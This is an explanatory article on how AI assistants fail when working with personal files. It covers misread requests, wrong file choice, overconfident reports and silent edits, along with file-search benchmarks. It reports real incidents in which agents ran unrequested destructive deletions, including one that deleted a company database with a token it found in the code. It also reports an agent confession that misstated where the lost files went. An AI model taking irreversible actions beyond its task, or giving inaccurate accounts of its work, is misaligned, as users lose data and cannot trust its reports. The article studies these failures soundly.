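# How AI assistants go wrong on personal files: wrong file selection, misread goals and overconfident summaries

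## How an assistant works through personal files, and where it can go wrong

An AI assistant, or agent, is a language model that can use tools and take several steps without a person ordering each one. The tools may include a file search, a command line, a spreadsheet editor or an email account. The software around the model, called the harness, supplies the tools, keeps a record of the work so far and sets what the model is allowed to access. Companies now sell assistants that work on a person's own computer. *MyPCBench* (2026), a benchmark (a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule) for such assistants, names OpenClaw and Anthropic's Claude Cowork as examples. The user makes a request in a sentence or two, and the assistant searches the folders, opens what it finds, and then answers or changes files.

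Most mistakes are ordinary, such as using an old version of a document, picking the wrong year, or leaving a month out of a total, though assistants have also deleted files their owners wanted to keep. Errors can be easy to miss because a wrong result usually looks as finished as a right one, and people tend to hand over this work to avoid going through the files themselves.

### From the request to the result

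In an invented example, a landlord with a flat in the UK asks her assistant in May 2026 for "what I paid for the flat's insurance last year", so she can send it to her accountant.

The model then works in a loop, in which it reads the request, calls a tool, receives the tool's output and repeats, as Anthropic's *How the agent loop works* describes for the company's own product. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* divides the work into three phases that blend together: gathering context, taking action and verifying results. According to Anthropic's *Loop engineering*, the loop ends when Claude "judges it has completed the task" or needs more context. This stopping rule is weaker for personal files than for programming, because a programmer can often supply tests that pass or fail, whereas a sum of insurance payments comes with no such test.

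For a file task the loop covers roughly seven steps, and an assistant may go back and forth between them.

1. **Interpreting the request.** The model has to settle which flat, which policy and which twelve months the landlord means. Her sentence fixes none of these. It is an underspecified request: it leaves out something needed to tell the right result from a wrong one. The assistant can ask her, look for clues in the files, or pick a reading and carry on.
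2. **Listing and searching.** The assistant lists folders and searches by file name, by words inside files or by similarity of meaning. Whatever these commands fail to return does not exist as far as the rest of the task is concerned.
3. **Choosing files.** From the results the assistant picks what to open. The evidence set is the files, and the places in them, that the answer depends on. Here it is twelve monthly bank statements and one line in each.
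4. **Converting and reading.** The harness turns a PDF into text, a spreadsheet into rows, a scan into recognised characters. Columns can slip in the process, and a poor scan can come out blank.
5. **Reasoning.** The model adds up the payments, compares dates and deals with files that disagree.
6. **Acting.** The assistant may write the total into a spreadsheet, rename a file or send an email. A destructive action is one that deletes, overwrites or moves files in a way that is hard to undo.
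7. **Reporting.** The assistant tells the user what it found and did. Many users will read nothing else.

### What makes personal files hard

*What's in People's Digital File Collections?* (Dinneen and Julien, 2019) examined 348 collections, which volunteers had scanned on their own machines between 2016 and 2018. The 39 collections in purely personal use typically held 45,000 to 85,000 files in 7,000 to 21,000 folders. About 20% to 26% of the files in a typical personal collection were counted as duplicates. The study compared only file names, so two unrelated files called "scan.pdf" counted as duplicates and a renamed copy did not. The figure is therefore a rough guide to how much content people store twice, but a better guide to how often a file name fails to identify a single file, which is the problem an assistant faces.

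Multiple versions of a file cause more trouble than exact copies because the differences between them matter. *Workspace-Bench 1.0* (Tang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) uses simulated office workspaces containing series such as "report_v1", "report_reviewed" and "report_final". It describes assistants picking an outdated version because they could not distinguish what a file's name suggested from how recent the file was. People also have trouble finding files. In *Factors hindering shared files retrieval*, 289 participants tried to retrieve 1,557 of their own shared files, and large collections, multiple versions, deep folders and a long gap since the last retrieval all hindered them. Part of the difficulty therefore comes from the files and would remain even with a perfect model.

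People also name files and folders according to private habits. The landlord may keep the flat's papers in a folder named after the street or a tenant who left years ago. Her computer also holds other people's records, such as a partner's car policy and a parent's home insurance. When she writes "my" or "the flat", she means one person and one property, but a search tool can match the words to several. File formats also vary. Dinneen and Julien counted 85,000 file extensions across their sample, nearly all of them rare, and the workspaces of Tang and colleagues contain 74 file types.

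A benchmark has a reference answer for every task, but the landlord can check the assistant's answer only against her memory, and she asked because she did not remember the figure. To make fair scoring possible, *HippoCamp* (Yang, Tian and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of questions about personal file systems, uses files from people who had at least two independent items supporting each key personal fact, and merges them into three fictional users. This also removes the gaps that real collections have. The three users together have a little over 2,000 files, and the workspaces of Tang and colleagues average about 4,100 each. Real collections are more than ten times larger, although many of the extra files are system and programming files that people are unlikely to ask about. On balance, these tests probably make the search step look easier than it is in real collections.

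### Three main failures, and silent corruption

The landlord pays her insurer on the 15th of each month, £95 until March 2025 and £105 from April 2025 to March 2026. Her folders also contain a quote from another insurer for £98 a month, which she never accepted. An assistant could easily arrive at four different totals from these files.

| What the assistant adds up | Sum | Total | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
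| Payments in the tax year 2025-26 | 12 × £105 | £1,260 | What the accountant needs |
| Payments in calendar 2025 | 3 × £95 + 9 × £105 | £1,230 | Misread goal |
| The unaccepted quote | 12 × £98 | £1,176 | Wrong file selection |
| Calendar 2025 without September | 3 × £95 + 8 × £105 | £1,125 | Overconfident summary, if the assistant reports it as the full year |

A **misread goal** means carrying out a task that fits the words of the request but not what the user wanted. The error happens at the interpreting step. To the landlord's accountant, "last year" means the tax year. The *Property Rental Toolkit* from HMRC, the UK tax authority, has landlords work out profits for the year to 5 April. LITRG's *Working out property income* explains that landlords with rents under £150,000 normally use the cash basis, which counts expenses they actually paid during the tax year. HMRC's *PIM1094* gives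 the example of a cleaning bill dated 31 March 2020 and paid on 22 April 2020, which belongs to 2020-21 because the payment date determines the tax year. The landlord's twelve payments from 15 April 2025 to 15 March 2026 therefore make up her 2025-26 figure. The calendar-year total of £1,230 is a correct sum from genuine statements and a fair reading of her words, but it is the wrong figure for the accountant, whom she mentioned.

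**Wrong file selection** means relying or acting on a file other than the one the task needs, such as an old version, a draft, a near-duplicate or another person's record. It happens when the assistant chooses a file, though a poor search often makes it more likely. The quote is easy to choose by mistake because it has the flat's address, the word "insurance" and an annual price on one page, while a bank statement may show only an abbreviated company name and an amount.

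An **overconfident summary** is a report that claims more than the files the assistant read, or the work it did, can support. The error occurs at the reporting step, even if the gap arose earlier. For example, if the September statement was missing from the folder, the assistant could accurately report "£1,125 from eleven statements, September not found". Reporting "You paid £1,125 in 2025" would be overconfident because it lacks grounding, which means basing each claim on content read in the files. That total would also reflect a misread goal, because the accountant wanted the figure for the tax year rather than the calendar year.

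**Silent corruption** is an unrequested change to a document's content that the assistant makes at the acting step and does not report. Suppose the landlord has the assistant enter the insurance total in her spreadsheet of costs. It enters the right number and saves the sheet, but also changes a repair bill from £1,080 to £1,008. She asked about insurance, so she has no reason to look at the repairs line, and only a comparison with the earlier copy would reveal the change.

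None of the wrong totals looks absurd, and the calendar-year one is only £30 out.

A test question from Yang and colleagues shows how different systems can fail at different steps of the same request. They asked, on behalf of a fictional user, "Based on my records, what do I usually do each week for my health?" The answer was spread across calendar entries, running logs, photos, voice memos, notes and emails. A standard retrieval system, which fetches the passages closest in meaning to the question and writes an answer from them, fetched a Walmart financial report and concluded that the records contained nothing relevant. Search-R1, a model trained to search in several rounds, gave general health advice although the health files were there. An agent running GPT-5.2 on a command line made up a file called "Health_Journal_2024_Q4.txt" and then reported that it could not open it. ChatGPT's agent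 mode found real health records but attributed the routine in them to the user's pet. This is only one question, chosen because it was instructive, and newer models have since replaced these ones. The example is still useful because it shows where each system went wrong, which a reader could not have told from the four answers alone.

### Measuring the choice of files

Researchers score file selection by comparing the files an assistant chose with the files the task needed. Tang and colleagues use the usual formulas:

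- precision = needed files among those chosen ÷ all files chosen
- recall = needed files among those chosen ÷ all files needed
- F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so a low value of either pulls it down. If the landlord's assistant opens the statements for calendar 2025 when the task needs April 2025 to March 2026, nine of its twelve files are right, and all three scores are 75%. If it opens eleven of the twelve needed statements and nothing else, precision is 100%, recall 92% and F1 96%, but the total is a month short. If it opens all twelve plus 36 irrelevant files, F1 drops to 40%, though the total may well be correct.

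An assistant's file score and answer score can differ in either direction. Yang and colleagues found that some systems retrieved relevant files but answered wrongly, while others answered correctly without retrieving the files that the annotators had marked, possibly by drawing on the model's general knowledge. Tang and colleagues also scored whether assistants worked out the links between files, such as which report came from which spreadsheet. Assistants scored clearly lower on this than on finding the files. This matters when there are several versions of a file, because telling them apart depends on knowing how they are related.

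### How errors add up

Suppose an assistant interprets the request correctly 90% of the time, chooses the right files 90% of the time and reads them correctly 90% of the time. If these steps are independent, all three succeed about 73% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.729). The success rate falls steeply as steps are added. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) calculates that with 99% reliability per step, the chance of a flawless run falls below one half at 69 steps.

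They rightly call this "only a baseline", since errors at different steps share causes in practice. A messy folder, for example, makes it harder both to choose files and to read them. All three steps would succeed together 90% of the time if the three errors always fell on the same tasks, and 70% of the time if they never coincided. Assuming independence gives a figure near the bottom of that range.

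An early mistake can also carry through later steps. Once the assistant has settled on calendar 2025, it will search for the wrong months, read them accurately and add them up correctly. Some evidence suggests that models also get worse after a mistake. Wang and colleagues report that Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, found that planting wrong outputs in a model's history lowered its later accuracy. Because the researchers inserted the errors themselves, this is evidence that the errors caused the drop. Sinha and colleagues also read annotated failures on three agent benchmarks and estimated that 20%, 48% and 33% of them resembled this pattern. These estimates are much weaker evidence because they rest on judging by eye which failures look alike.

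If errors become more frequent after the first one, recovery becomes less likely, but the chance of a flawless run doesn't change because the first error has already ruled it out. Wang and colleagues illustrate the importance of recovery with a toy model. An assistant that is on track has a 3% chance per step of making an error, and one that is in error has a 5% chance per step of failing permanently. Without recovery, about 10% of runs avoid permanent failure over 100 steps. If an assistant in error has a 25% chance per step of correcting itself, about 60% do. The inputs are invented, so only the direction of the effect is informative.

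Wang and colleagues examined 95 failed runs by teams of cooperating agents. Errors typically entered about a fifth of the way through. In 72% of the runs, evidence contradicting the error appeared before the end, and in 88% of those runs no agent acted on it. For the landlord, such evidence would be a folder listing that shows eleven statements. The figures call for some caution because a language model annotated the runs, with no human check of agreement, and the tasks were mostly question answering and programming in sandboxes. Because the sample included only failed runs, the study doesn't show how often agents catch an error and go on to succeed.

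Different kinds of evidence on these failures answer different questions. Reported incidents show that a failure can happen to a real person with real files, but they give no rate because nobody counts the uneventful sessions. Tests of finding files and of handling unclear requests do give rates, but only for particular models on particular collections, and with an answer key that real users lack. Comparing answers with their sources shows how often claims go beyond the text, but can miss a faithful summary of the wrong document. Experiments with repeated editing can measure silent corruption exactly because the researchers have the original, though their chains of edits may be longer than most people's. Studies of users show what reviewers notice, usually in documents that matter little to them. Tests of checks are the most useful for practical advice, if they compare the same tasks with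 and without the check and count false alarms. Any score applies only to the model and harness tested. A newer model may well do better, but only a new test can show by how much and on which of the seven steps.

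## Reported cases of deleted and lost files

Most of the widely reported file losses of 2025 and 2026 began when someone asked an assistant to do a routine task, such as tidying a desktop, making a backup or updating page numbers. The assistant removed files that were unrelated to the task or that the task should have protected. The accounts usually start with a post by the person affected, sometimes with a screenshot or log attached.

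### A folder of family photos

In February 2026 Nick Davidov, a venture capitalist in San Francisco, asked Claude Cowork to organise his wife's desktop. According to his post on X, quoted in the Indian Express article *‘I nearly had a heart attack’*, the assistant asked for permission to delete temporary Microsoft Office files and he gave it. It then deleted a folder containing the photos his wife had taken over 15 years.

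Landymore's *Blundering Husband Asks Claude AI to “Organize” Wife’s PC* quotes a screenshot of the assistant's message, which said that a script had run the command `rm -rf` on what it "thought was a separate empty folder" but was actually the existing "photos" directory. One possible cause is that a Mac normally treats "Photos" and "photos" as the same name, so a script that created one and deleted the other would be acting on a single folder. This explanation fits the message, but it is a guess, and Davidov did not report it.

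The user had approved the deletion of Office files, but he also lost his photos during a renaming step. His account mentions no other approval request. An approval prompt protects the user only if it describes what the assistant then does.

The photos were not in the trash either, because the command `rm` skips it. When a person deletes a file in the Mac's Finder or in Windows Explorer, the program normally moves it to a holding folder, from which the person can restore it. `rm` instead has the operating system remove the file's name from its directory, and once the file has no names left, the system can reuse its space. The option `-r` extends the command to everything inside a folder, and `-f` suppresses confirmation prompts. The Windows equivalent is `rmdir` with its recursive and quiet options.

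Recovery programs can sometimes find a deleted file's contents before anything overwrites them. Recovery is less likely on a solid-state drive because the operating system uses the TRIM command to mark blocks it no longer needs, and the drive may then clear them. Davidov wrote that recovery tools found nothing.

The ordinary iCloud copy did not help at first either, because iCloud had already synchronised the new folder structure, without the photos. His wife had no backup in Time Machine, Apple's backup program. Apple's support staff then pointed him to a feature that keeps files for 30 days after they are removed from iCloud Drive, and he watched tens of thousands of files load.

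### A home directory taken for a stray backup

In August 2026, a Reddit user asked Claude Opus 5 to back up their system. The assistant apparently concluded that it had put the backup in the wrong place and tried to remove the misplaced copy. Tom's Hardware's *Claude Opus 5 mistakenly deletes dev’s entire profile directory during routine backup* gives the command as `rm -rf "/c/Users/harih/"`. That path is the user's profile folder, where Windows keeps documents, desktop files and settings.

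The assistant seems to have been confused by two ways of writing the same folder's path. Windows writes it as `C:\Users\harih`, while a Unix-style shell running on Windows writes `/c/Users/harih`. According to Tom's Hardware's reconstruction, the assistant expected the Windows form and treated the other as a temporary backup. It then told the user "Sorry, typo," but the path was valid and the assistant had misidentified the folder.

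The user said they had lost their "entire drive", but the command covers only the profile folder. Small discrepancies like this are why the text of a command is better evidence than anyone's description of it. It is unclear whether the user recovered the files.

A similar command from Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, had deleted a developer's files in December 2025. Docker's *Coding agent horror stories the rm rf incident* gives the command as `rm -rf tests/ patches/ plan/ ~/`. The first three items are project folders, but `~` means the user's whole home directory. The developer lost documents, family photos and the Keychain, the Mac's store of passwords, which left Claude Code unable to connect to its own service. Docker sells software that isolates programs from the rest of a computer, so it has a commercial interest in stories like this, but anyone can check what the command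 would do. Why Claude Code included the home directory can't be determined from the command.

Path errors also occur with models from companies other than Anthropic. Gizmochina's *Single character in AI generated script wipes developers hard drive* (2026) describes a user who asked OpenAI's Codex for a script to remove Python cache folders. Codex apparently targeted the right folders, but its script passed each path from PowerShell to an older Windows command interpreter, using a backslash to protect the quotation marks around the path. This protection failed when the text passed between the two programs, and the path was reduced to a single backslash, which Windows treats as the root of the current drive. A silent, recursive deletion then emptied the user's F: drive, including project files.

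### Folders that lead somewhere else

A junction is a feature of NTFS, the usual Windows file system. It looks like an ordinary folder, but opening it leads to another folder on the same computer. Deleting the junction itself leaves the other folder intact, while deleting everything "inside" it deletes the other folder's contents. Symbolic links work similarly, but Windows stores them as a different kind of object, so a program that checks only for symbolic links can miss a junction.

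In September 2026 a developer posted on Reddit that Claude Code had deleted about 48,000 of his working files through junctions (links between folders). TechRadar's *'I broke something'* describes the job as eleven repairs to software for analysing historical stock-options data. He had told the assistant to work on copies of the relevant files and leave the originals alone. Ten of the repairs went smoothly, and the eleventh involved rebuilding a test environment, which he called a mirror.

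Centrum.cz's *AI dostala přístup k počítači*, a Czech report, gives the fullest account of how the deletion happened. The old mirror held 7,332 ordinary files and 614 junctions, which pointed back to the live working files. The assistant wrote a Python script to clear out the mirror and designed it not to follow symbolic links, but the script followed the junctions and deleted live working files too.

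The deletion removed 55,550 files, of which 48,218 were live. It took 103 seconds, according to the posted logs, or roughly 540 files a second, so watching the screen would have helped little. The assistant then addressed the developer by name, told him to stop and read, and wrote "I broke something."

He had kept the project's history in Git, a program that stores successive versions of files. The script also deleted Git's stored contents and history, because it had access to them. An index listing 7,221 file paths survived, but the data for those files was gone. Commenters suggested recovery software and Windows' shadow copies, but it is unclear whether either worked.

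In this case the assistant had a correct instruction and had built a safeguard for it, but the safeguard covered a different kind of pointer from the one in the folder.

*AI-assistenten skulle städa datorn* (Habbe, 2026) describes a loss reported in August 2026. The developer Sebastien Guillemot wanted a system to delete the temporary files his AI assistants left behind. During a security review, Claude Opus 4.8 found that a link in the temporary folder could lead the clean-up script into other parts of the computer. The remedy was a "safe" deletion tool meant to delete only temporary files. To test that restriction, the assistant ran the tool on Guillemot's home directory, expecting the deletion to be blocked. The tool deleted about 700 gigabytes of data and left the temporary files in place. The assistant had used the path it intended, but its mistake was to test the restriction on files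 that had no other protection.

### Moving files into a folder that did not exist

In July 2025, Google's Gemini CLI, a command-line assistant, lost files belonging to Anuraag Gupta, a product manager, without running a deletion command. Gupta had asked it to rename a folder and move its contents into a new one. According to the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of reported harms from AI, Gemini CLI correctly noted that it could not rename the folder it was working in, and proposed creating a new folder and moving the files there. The command to create the folder failed, but the assistant continued as though it had worked.

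According to the AI Incident Database's summary of *Incident 1178*, a series of file moves overwrote all but one file. This can happen when the destination folder doesn't exist, because a move command may treat the folder's name as a new name for the file. Each file moved then replaces the one before it, until only the last is left. Attempts to reverse the moves reportedly failed.

Gupta posted what he presented as the complete session record, which makes this one of the better documented cases. The product was from an earlier generation, so the case is weak evidence of how often current assistants miss a failed command. But any assistant that moves files without checking that the destination exists runs the same risk, whatever model it uses.

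### Lecture notes deleted for no known reason

William Baude, a law professor at the University of Chicago, asked Claude to update the page numbers in an older set of lecture notes and went to lunch. Tom's Hardware's *Rogue Claude AI tasked with renumbering pages*, published on 6 November 2026, reports that when he returned, his current syllabus and a year of constitutional law notes were gone.

The assistant left Baude an unusually informative message, which NDTV quotes from his screenshot. It listed the final syllabus for autumn 2026 and all the "top-level" class notes from 2023 as accidentally deleted and not restored. It also reported that the page check had found one wrong citation, page 485 instead of 484, and that the notes themselves had not been edited. The assistant asked whether Baude could restore the files from Dropbox or wanted it to try. He restored everything through Dropbox's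 version history.

According to IT之家's *教授法学教授尝试利用 Anthropic 更新讲义页码，反被 AI 删除全年课堂笔记*, the assistant told Baude it had deleted a year of his class notes before he noticed, so this case did not involve an overconfident summary. When he objected, it blamed its own "carelessness", which doesn't explain what caused the deletion.

The cause remains unknown. Prothom Alo, a Bangladeshi newspaper, notes that Baude had given no instruction to organise files and did not disclose which version of Claude he was using. Updating page numbers doesn't require deleting anything. The assistant might have been deleting working copies and deleted the originals too, but that is speculation. The case should not count as evidence of path confusion until someone publishes the commands the assistant ran.

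### An untested assumption before an irreversible step

In most of the losses other than Baude's, the assistant understood the request well enough but acted on a file path that did not lead where it assumed. This is wrong file selection at the point where the assistant acts. The last column of the table below gives the evidence for what the assistant assumed in each case, which is often weaker than the evidence that files were lost.

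| Case | Assumption behind the step | What was true | Basis for the assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Davidov's photos | The folder was separate and empty | It held 15 years of photos | The assistant's later message |
| August 2026 backup | The path led to a misplaced backup | It led to the user's profile folder | A reporter's reconstruction around the command |
| Junctions | The script would stay inside the test copy | 614 pointers led to live files | The developer's account and posted logs |
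| Gemini CLI | The new folder existed | The command to create it had failed | A session record posted by the user |
| Codex script | The path would survive a change of program | It shrank to the root of the drive | The user's explanation of the script |
| Guillemot's test | The tool would refuse | It carried out the deletion | The developer's account |

Several of these assumptions were easy to test. Listing the supposedly empty folder would have shown photos in it, and listing the new destination would have shown that it didn't exist. Problems with junctions and quotation marks are harder to catch, since the path can look right and still lead to the wrong place.

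The same mistake does far less harm when an assistant is only reading files. If the landlord's assistant opens the wrong insurance folder, she gets a wrong total and can ask again. If it deletes the folder because it assumes the folder is a duplicate, she may also lose the statements she would need to check the total. The harm therefore depends heavily on whether the assistant tests its assumption before taking an irreversible step.

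Tom's Guide's *'I guessed instead of verifying'* describes a similar sequence at a company. An assistant found mismatched credentials in a test environment, decided that a storage volume was the problem, and deleted it with an access token it had found in the code. The company lost its database in nine seconds. The headline quotes the assistant's own account, which closely matches the pattern here.

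### Why a confession is weak evidence

An assistant's explanation for losing a file does not establish why it acted. After the loss, the model reads the record of the session and writes an account that fits it. It can often report correctly which command ran, because the command is in the record. But its only evidence of why it ran the command is whatever text it wrote at the time, and it may fill any gaps with a plausible explanation.

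The Gemini case shows how such an account can mislead. frontpage, which copies a discussion of the case from the forum Hacker News, reproduces the assistant's confession. The assistant blamed the loss on a folder command that "likely failed silently" and on moves that had sent the files "to an unknown location". According to the database, the moves had overwritten nearly all of the files. A user who trusted the confession would have searched for files that no longer existed.

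Commenters in that discussion disagreed about whether it is useful to ask an assistant to explain itself. One argued that a model has no insight into its own choices and only imitates how a person might answer. Another replied that it can read the session log, which users often can't see in full, and may spot a failed command or an output that the harness cut short. A third suggested giving a model an invented log and asking it to explain its actions, predicting that it would readily explain things it never did. These are users' opinions, not research, but the second and third are compatible. An assistant's explanation can help users find the relevant part of the log, though it is a poor substitute for reading the log itself.

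Screenshots are somewhat better evidence because they show what the assistant wrote, though not whether it was true. A log of commands and outputs is better still if it is genuine and complete.

### What case reports cannot show

Even a list of twenty such cases would give no rate, since there is no count of the sessions that went well.

Dramatic losses also spread further than minor ones, such as a deleted folder of old receipts. NDTV reported that Baude's post had over two million views, and TechRadar counted more than 1,400 responses to the junction post within five days. Losses that nobody notices don't get posted at all, so the cases probably over-represent assistants that report their own deletions. The messages to Baude and the junction developer are therefore not good evidence that assistants usually report what they have destroyed.

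The accounts come from users, who may leave out a permission they granted or an instruction they gave earlier. TechRadar's *48,000 files deleted in 103 seconds* uses the word "allegedly" and relies on a Reddit post that has since disappeared. Later reports retell the same post, so the heavy coverage doesn't independently confirm the story. The figures add up (7,332 intended deletions and 48,218 others make 55,550), but they all come from that post.

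Measuring how often AI assistants delete files requires tests. In *APEX-Agents*, Vidgen, Mann and colleagues (2026) gave eight models 480 tasks written by investment bankers, management consultants and corporate lawyers. The models worked in simulated offices averaging 166 files each. Each model attempted every task eight times, for a total of 30,720 runs. No task asked for a deletion, so the researchers could treat any deletion as unwanted.

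Deletions occurred in 36 runs, or 0.12%. GPT-5.2 accounted for 21 of these, Grok 4 for six, Gemini 3 Flash for five, and Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-OSS-120B for two each. GPT-5.2 made deletions in about 0.55% of its runs, or one in 183, while its predecessor, GPT-5, made none. Claude Opus 4.5 and Kimi K2 Thinking also made none.

With no deletions in 3,840 runs, the true rate could still be as high as about 0.08%, or one in 1,280, by the usual statistical rule of dividing three by the number of runs. It could be higher than that, because the rule assumes independent runs, and eight attempts at the same task are not independent.

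Claude Opus 4.5 made no deletions in this benchmark, although Claude products are involved in most of the reported cases. The difference may be due to how many people use Anthropic's tools on their own computers, the different tasks, or changes between models. Neither the news reports nor the benchmark is enough to determine which company's assistant is safest with personal files.

The 0.12% figure may be too low for household file chores. In 422 of the 480 tasks, the assistant only had to return a message, and the other 58 involved creating or editing a document, spreadsheet or presentation. Tidying, moving and backing up files are much more likely to involve deletion commands. The count might also miss files lost by overwriting, like Gupta's. On the other hand, the assistants were not allowed to ask for clarification, which might have prevented some deletions, and some of the deleted files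 could have been scratch files of no value.

Even a rate this low matters when people use assistants routinely. If someone hands over ten tasks a week, and each independently carries the benchmark's average risk, the chance of at least one unrequested deletion in a year is 1 − (1 − 0.00117)^520, or about 46%. A service that handles a million such tasks a day would produce around 1,170 runs with deletions daily. Most of the deletions might be trivial or easy to reverse, as Baude's was. But the average rate doesn't measure the size of a loss, and in the junction case one mistaken step removed 48,218 files.

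## Tests in which the assistant must find the right files

When an assistant reads the wrong file, the error is harder to notice than a deletion because every file stays where it was and the answer looks normal. Counting these errors requires a collection in which someone has marked the right files beforehand. The questions in HippoCamp, by Yang and colleagues, and the office tasks in Workspace-Bench, by Tang and colleagues, both have such markings. The best system in HippoCamp answered a little over half of the questions correctly, and the best one in Workspace-Bench met about 60% of the scoring criteria. Some of the errors result from how assistants search.

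### How assistants search

The quickest method is to look at file names. The assistant lists a folder, or searches for names that match a pattern such as `*insurance*`. This works if the owner named files after their contents, but fails for a name like "scan_0417.pdf". Names can also go out of date, as when a file is still called "final" after its owner has revised the document and saved the new version under another name. Even so, Yang and colleagues found that simple retrieval systems often relied on file and folder names when they should have used the contents.

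Keyword search looks for exact words. If the landlord's assistant searches for "insurance", it will find the unaccepted quote but may miss the bank statements, which may not contain the word. It will also miss a scan that has no searchable text. Keywords do little to distinguish a draft from the final version, because the two share nearly all their words.

Similarity search finds passages that are close in meaning to a question. The system splits the documents into passages in advance, and an embedding model turns each passage into a list of numbers, with similar lists for similar subjects. When a question arrives, the system converts it in the same way and fetches the passages whose lists are closest. This can match "cost of cover" to a passage about premiums. In standard retrieval, the model that writes the answer receives only the fetched passages.

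Some systems also check the passages they retrieve. In Self-RAG, one of the methods in HippoCamp, the model grades each passage for relevance, drops the weak ones and can rewrite the query if nothing good remains. This can remove passages on the wrong subject, but it will do much less to filter out an outdated draft, because the draft is still relevant to the question.

An assistant can also search roughly as a person would, by listing a folder, opening a promising file and using what it reads to decide where to look next. This lets it recover from a bad start and notice a date or a signature. But the method is slow, and the assistant decides when to stop. If the first file it opens gives a clear answer, it may stop without checking whether another file gives a different one.

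### How a draft can outrank the signed version

Similarity search usually ranks passages by the cosine of the angle between two lists of numbers:

similarity = (q · d) ÷ (|q| × |d|)

Here q is the list of numbers for the question and d is the list for the passage, both treated as vectors. The top of the fraction is the sum of the products of numbers in the same position, and the bottom is the product of the two vectors' lengths. The result is 1 when the vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles.

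Suppose the landlord asks, "What rent does the tenant pay for the flat?" Real embeddings have hundreds or thousands of numbers, none with a simple meaning, but this invented example uses two. The first measures how much a text concerns rent, and the second how much it concerns other terms of the tenancy. The question is entirely about rent, so its embedding is (1, 0).

| Passage from | Rent it gives | List | Similarity | Rank |
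|---|---|---|---|---|
| An email proposing a rent | £940 | (12, 5) | 0.92 | 1 |
| The draft agreement | £950 | (4, 3) | 0.80 | 2 |
| The signed agreement | £975 | (3, 4) | 0.60 | 3 |

The signed agreement ranks last because the passage containing its rent clause also covers the deposit, the due date and the penalty for late payment. If the system passes on only the top two passages, the model doesn't receive the £975 figure. It will probably answer £950, the figure in the draft agreement, since a draft agreement looks more official than an email, and it can cite a real document from the right folder.

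The formula measures topic and does not account for when someone wrote a passage, whose affairs it concerns or whether anyone signed it. An embedding can reflect a document's status if the passage itself includes the word "draft", but a label on the cover page no longer helps once the system has split the document into pieces. Yang and colleagues similarly point out that folder structure, attachments and version histories carry information that similarity alone does not capture.

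Sorting by modification date is also unreliable. If the landlord reopened the draft last week to reuse it for another tenant, and saved it, the draft is now the newest file. The evidence showing which file is the right one is usually in the signed document or in an email that says "signed copy attached", so an assistant has to open more than one candidate to find it.

### Three users and 581 questions

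Yang and colleagues interviewed more than 100 people to find files for their three fictional users: Bei Weiwei, a student who makes videos; Adam Turner, a legal executive; and Victoria Anne Clarke, a senior financial analyst. The roughly 2,000 files take up 42.4 gigabytes.

The 581 questions are either factual or profiling questions. Factual questions ask for something the files record, such as which class a set of notes comes from. Profiling questions require inferring something about the user from many files, for example to plan an afternoon that suits their commitments and routines. For each question, annotators recorded the smallest set of files that supports the answer. This was a single file for 354 questions and 111 files for "How long was my last stay in Japan?" GPT-4o marked each system's answer right or wrong by comparing it with the reference answer, and people audited a sample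 of its decisions.

ChatGPT Agent Mode, which OpenAI hosts, did best, scoring 62.8% on factual questions and 48.3% on profiling. Yang and colleagues explain on their leaderboard that both figures give the three users equal weight. Weighting every question equally lowers the factual score to 56.8%, because the student has the most factual questions and the worst results.

The profiling score of 48.3% is based on few questions. Nearly all the scores for individual users are multiples of five, which implies 20 questions per user and 29 correct answers out of 60 overall. The 95% margin of error is about 13 points either way.

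The product was also slow, averaging about 13 minutes per question, compared with five or six seconds for standard retrieval. It often returned incomplete answers or left out file references. The researchers reran a system when it produced nothing they could score, but not when its answer was wrong, so a person using the product would have seen more failures than the score includes.

### Finding a file and answering the question

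The systems that found the most files did not give the most correct answers. The table shows results on the factual questions. Every question counts equally, and recall and precision are measured in files.

| Search method and model | Correct answers | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard similarity search | 27.6% | 75.0% | 21.8% |
| Repeated similarity search, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 35.1% | 80.8% | 18.9% |
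| Listing and opening, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 21.7% | 33.9% | 24.2% |
| Listing and opening, GPT-5.2 | 45.7% | 47.6% | 18.0% |
| ChatGPT Agent Mode | 56.8% | 30.3% | 33.9% |

The two rows for Gemini 2.5 Flash come closest to a fair comparison of search methods because the model is the same. Similarity search found far more of the needed files and led to more correct answers, probably in part because the agents that listed and opened files couldn't search inside all the files at once. They had five commands: list files, read a file's metadata, read its text, view it as an image, or fetch the original. An assistant that can run a keyword search across a whole folder might do considerably better.

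With the same five commands, GPT-5.2 gave more than twice as many correct answers as Gemini 2.5 Flash. How well a model chooses and interprets files seems to matter at least as much as the search method. All of these models have newer successors, so the scores in the table are out of date. The comparison of search methods is less likely to be, though a stronger model could change it too.

Yang and colleagues conclude that most failures happen after the search, when a system has the right files but fails to tell them apart, combine them or check its answer. The high recall of the similarity methods partly supports this, but the score counts a file as found if the search returned any part of it. If the rent is on page 9 and the search returns only page 2, recall is 100% even though the model has not seen the rent. Some of the failures counted as happening after the search are therefore probably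 failures to find the right page.

They also call perception, the ability to interpret what a file contains, the most universal bottleneck. That claim relies on a breakdown by skill in which the labels for the two kinds of question, profiling and facts, appear to be swapped. Search-R1 scores 5.0% on profiling and 25.3% on facts in the main results, but its overall scores in the breakdown are 22.1% under profiling and 5.0% under facts. Other systems show the same reversal. If the labels are swapped, ChatGPT Agent Mode's low perception score of 28.5% belongs to the factual questions. On profiling, it would then have scored higher on perception (55.5%) than on search (49.1%), so the bottleneck would not be universal. The main results for the three users do not depend on this breakdown.

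### Right answers without the expected files

GPT-5.2 answered 48.2% of the factual questions correctly, averaged over the three users, with a file F1 of only 24.6%. These two numbers don't support the suggestion by Yang and colleagues that such answers come from general knowledge. As the table above shows, GPT-5.2's recall was about the same as its share of correct answers. Its F1 was low because it opened or named many files it didn't need, which lowered its precision. An assistant can do that and still read the file that contains the answer.

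ChatGPT Agent Mode's results are harder to explain. It answered 56.8% of the questions correctly with a recall of 30.3%, so it must have given many correct answers without naming all the files that the annotators had marked. It may have answered some of the analyst's questions from general knowledge. Her files include public company reports, and one question is about what drove Walmart's revenue growth, which a model could have learned in training. But it could not have used general knowledge to answer how long a student stayed in Japan.

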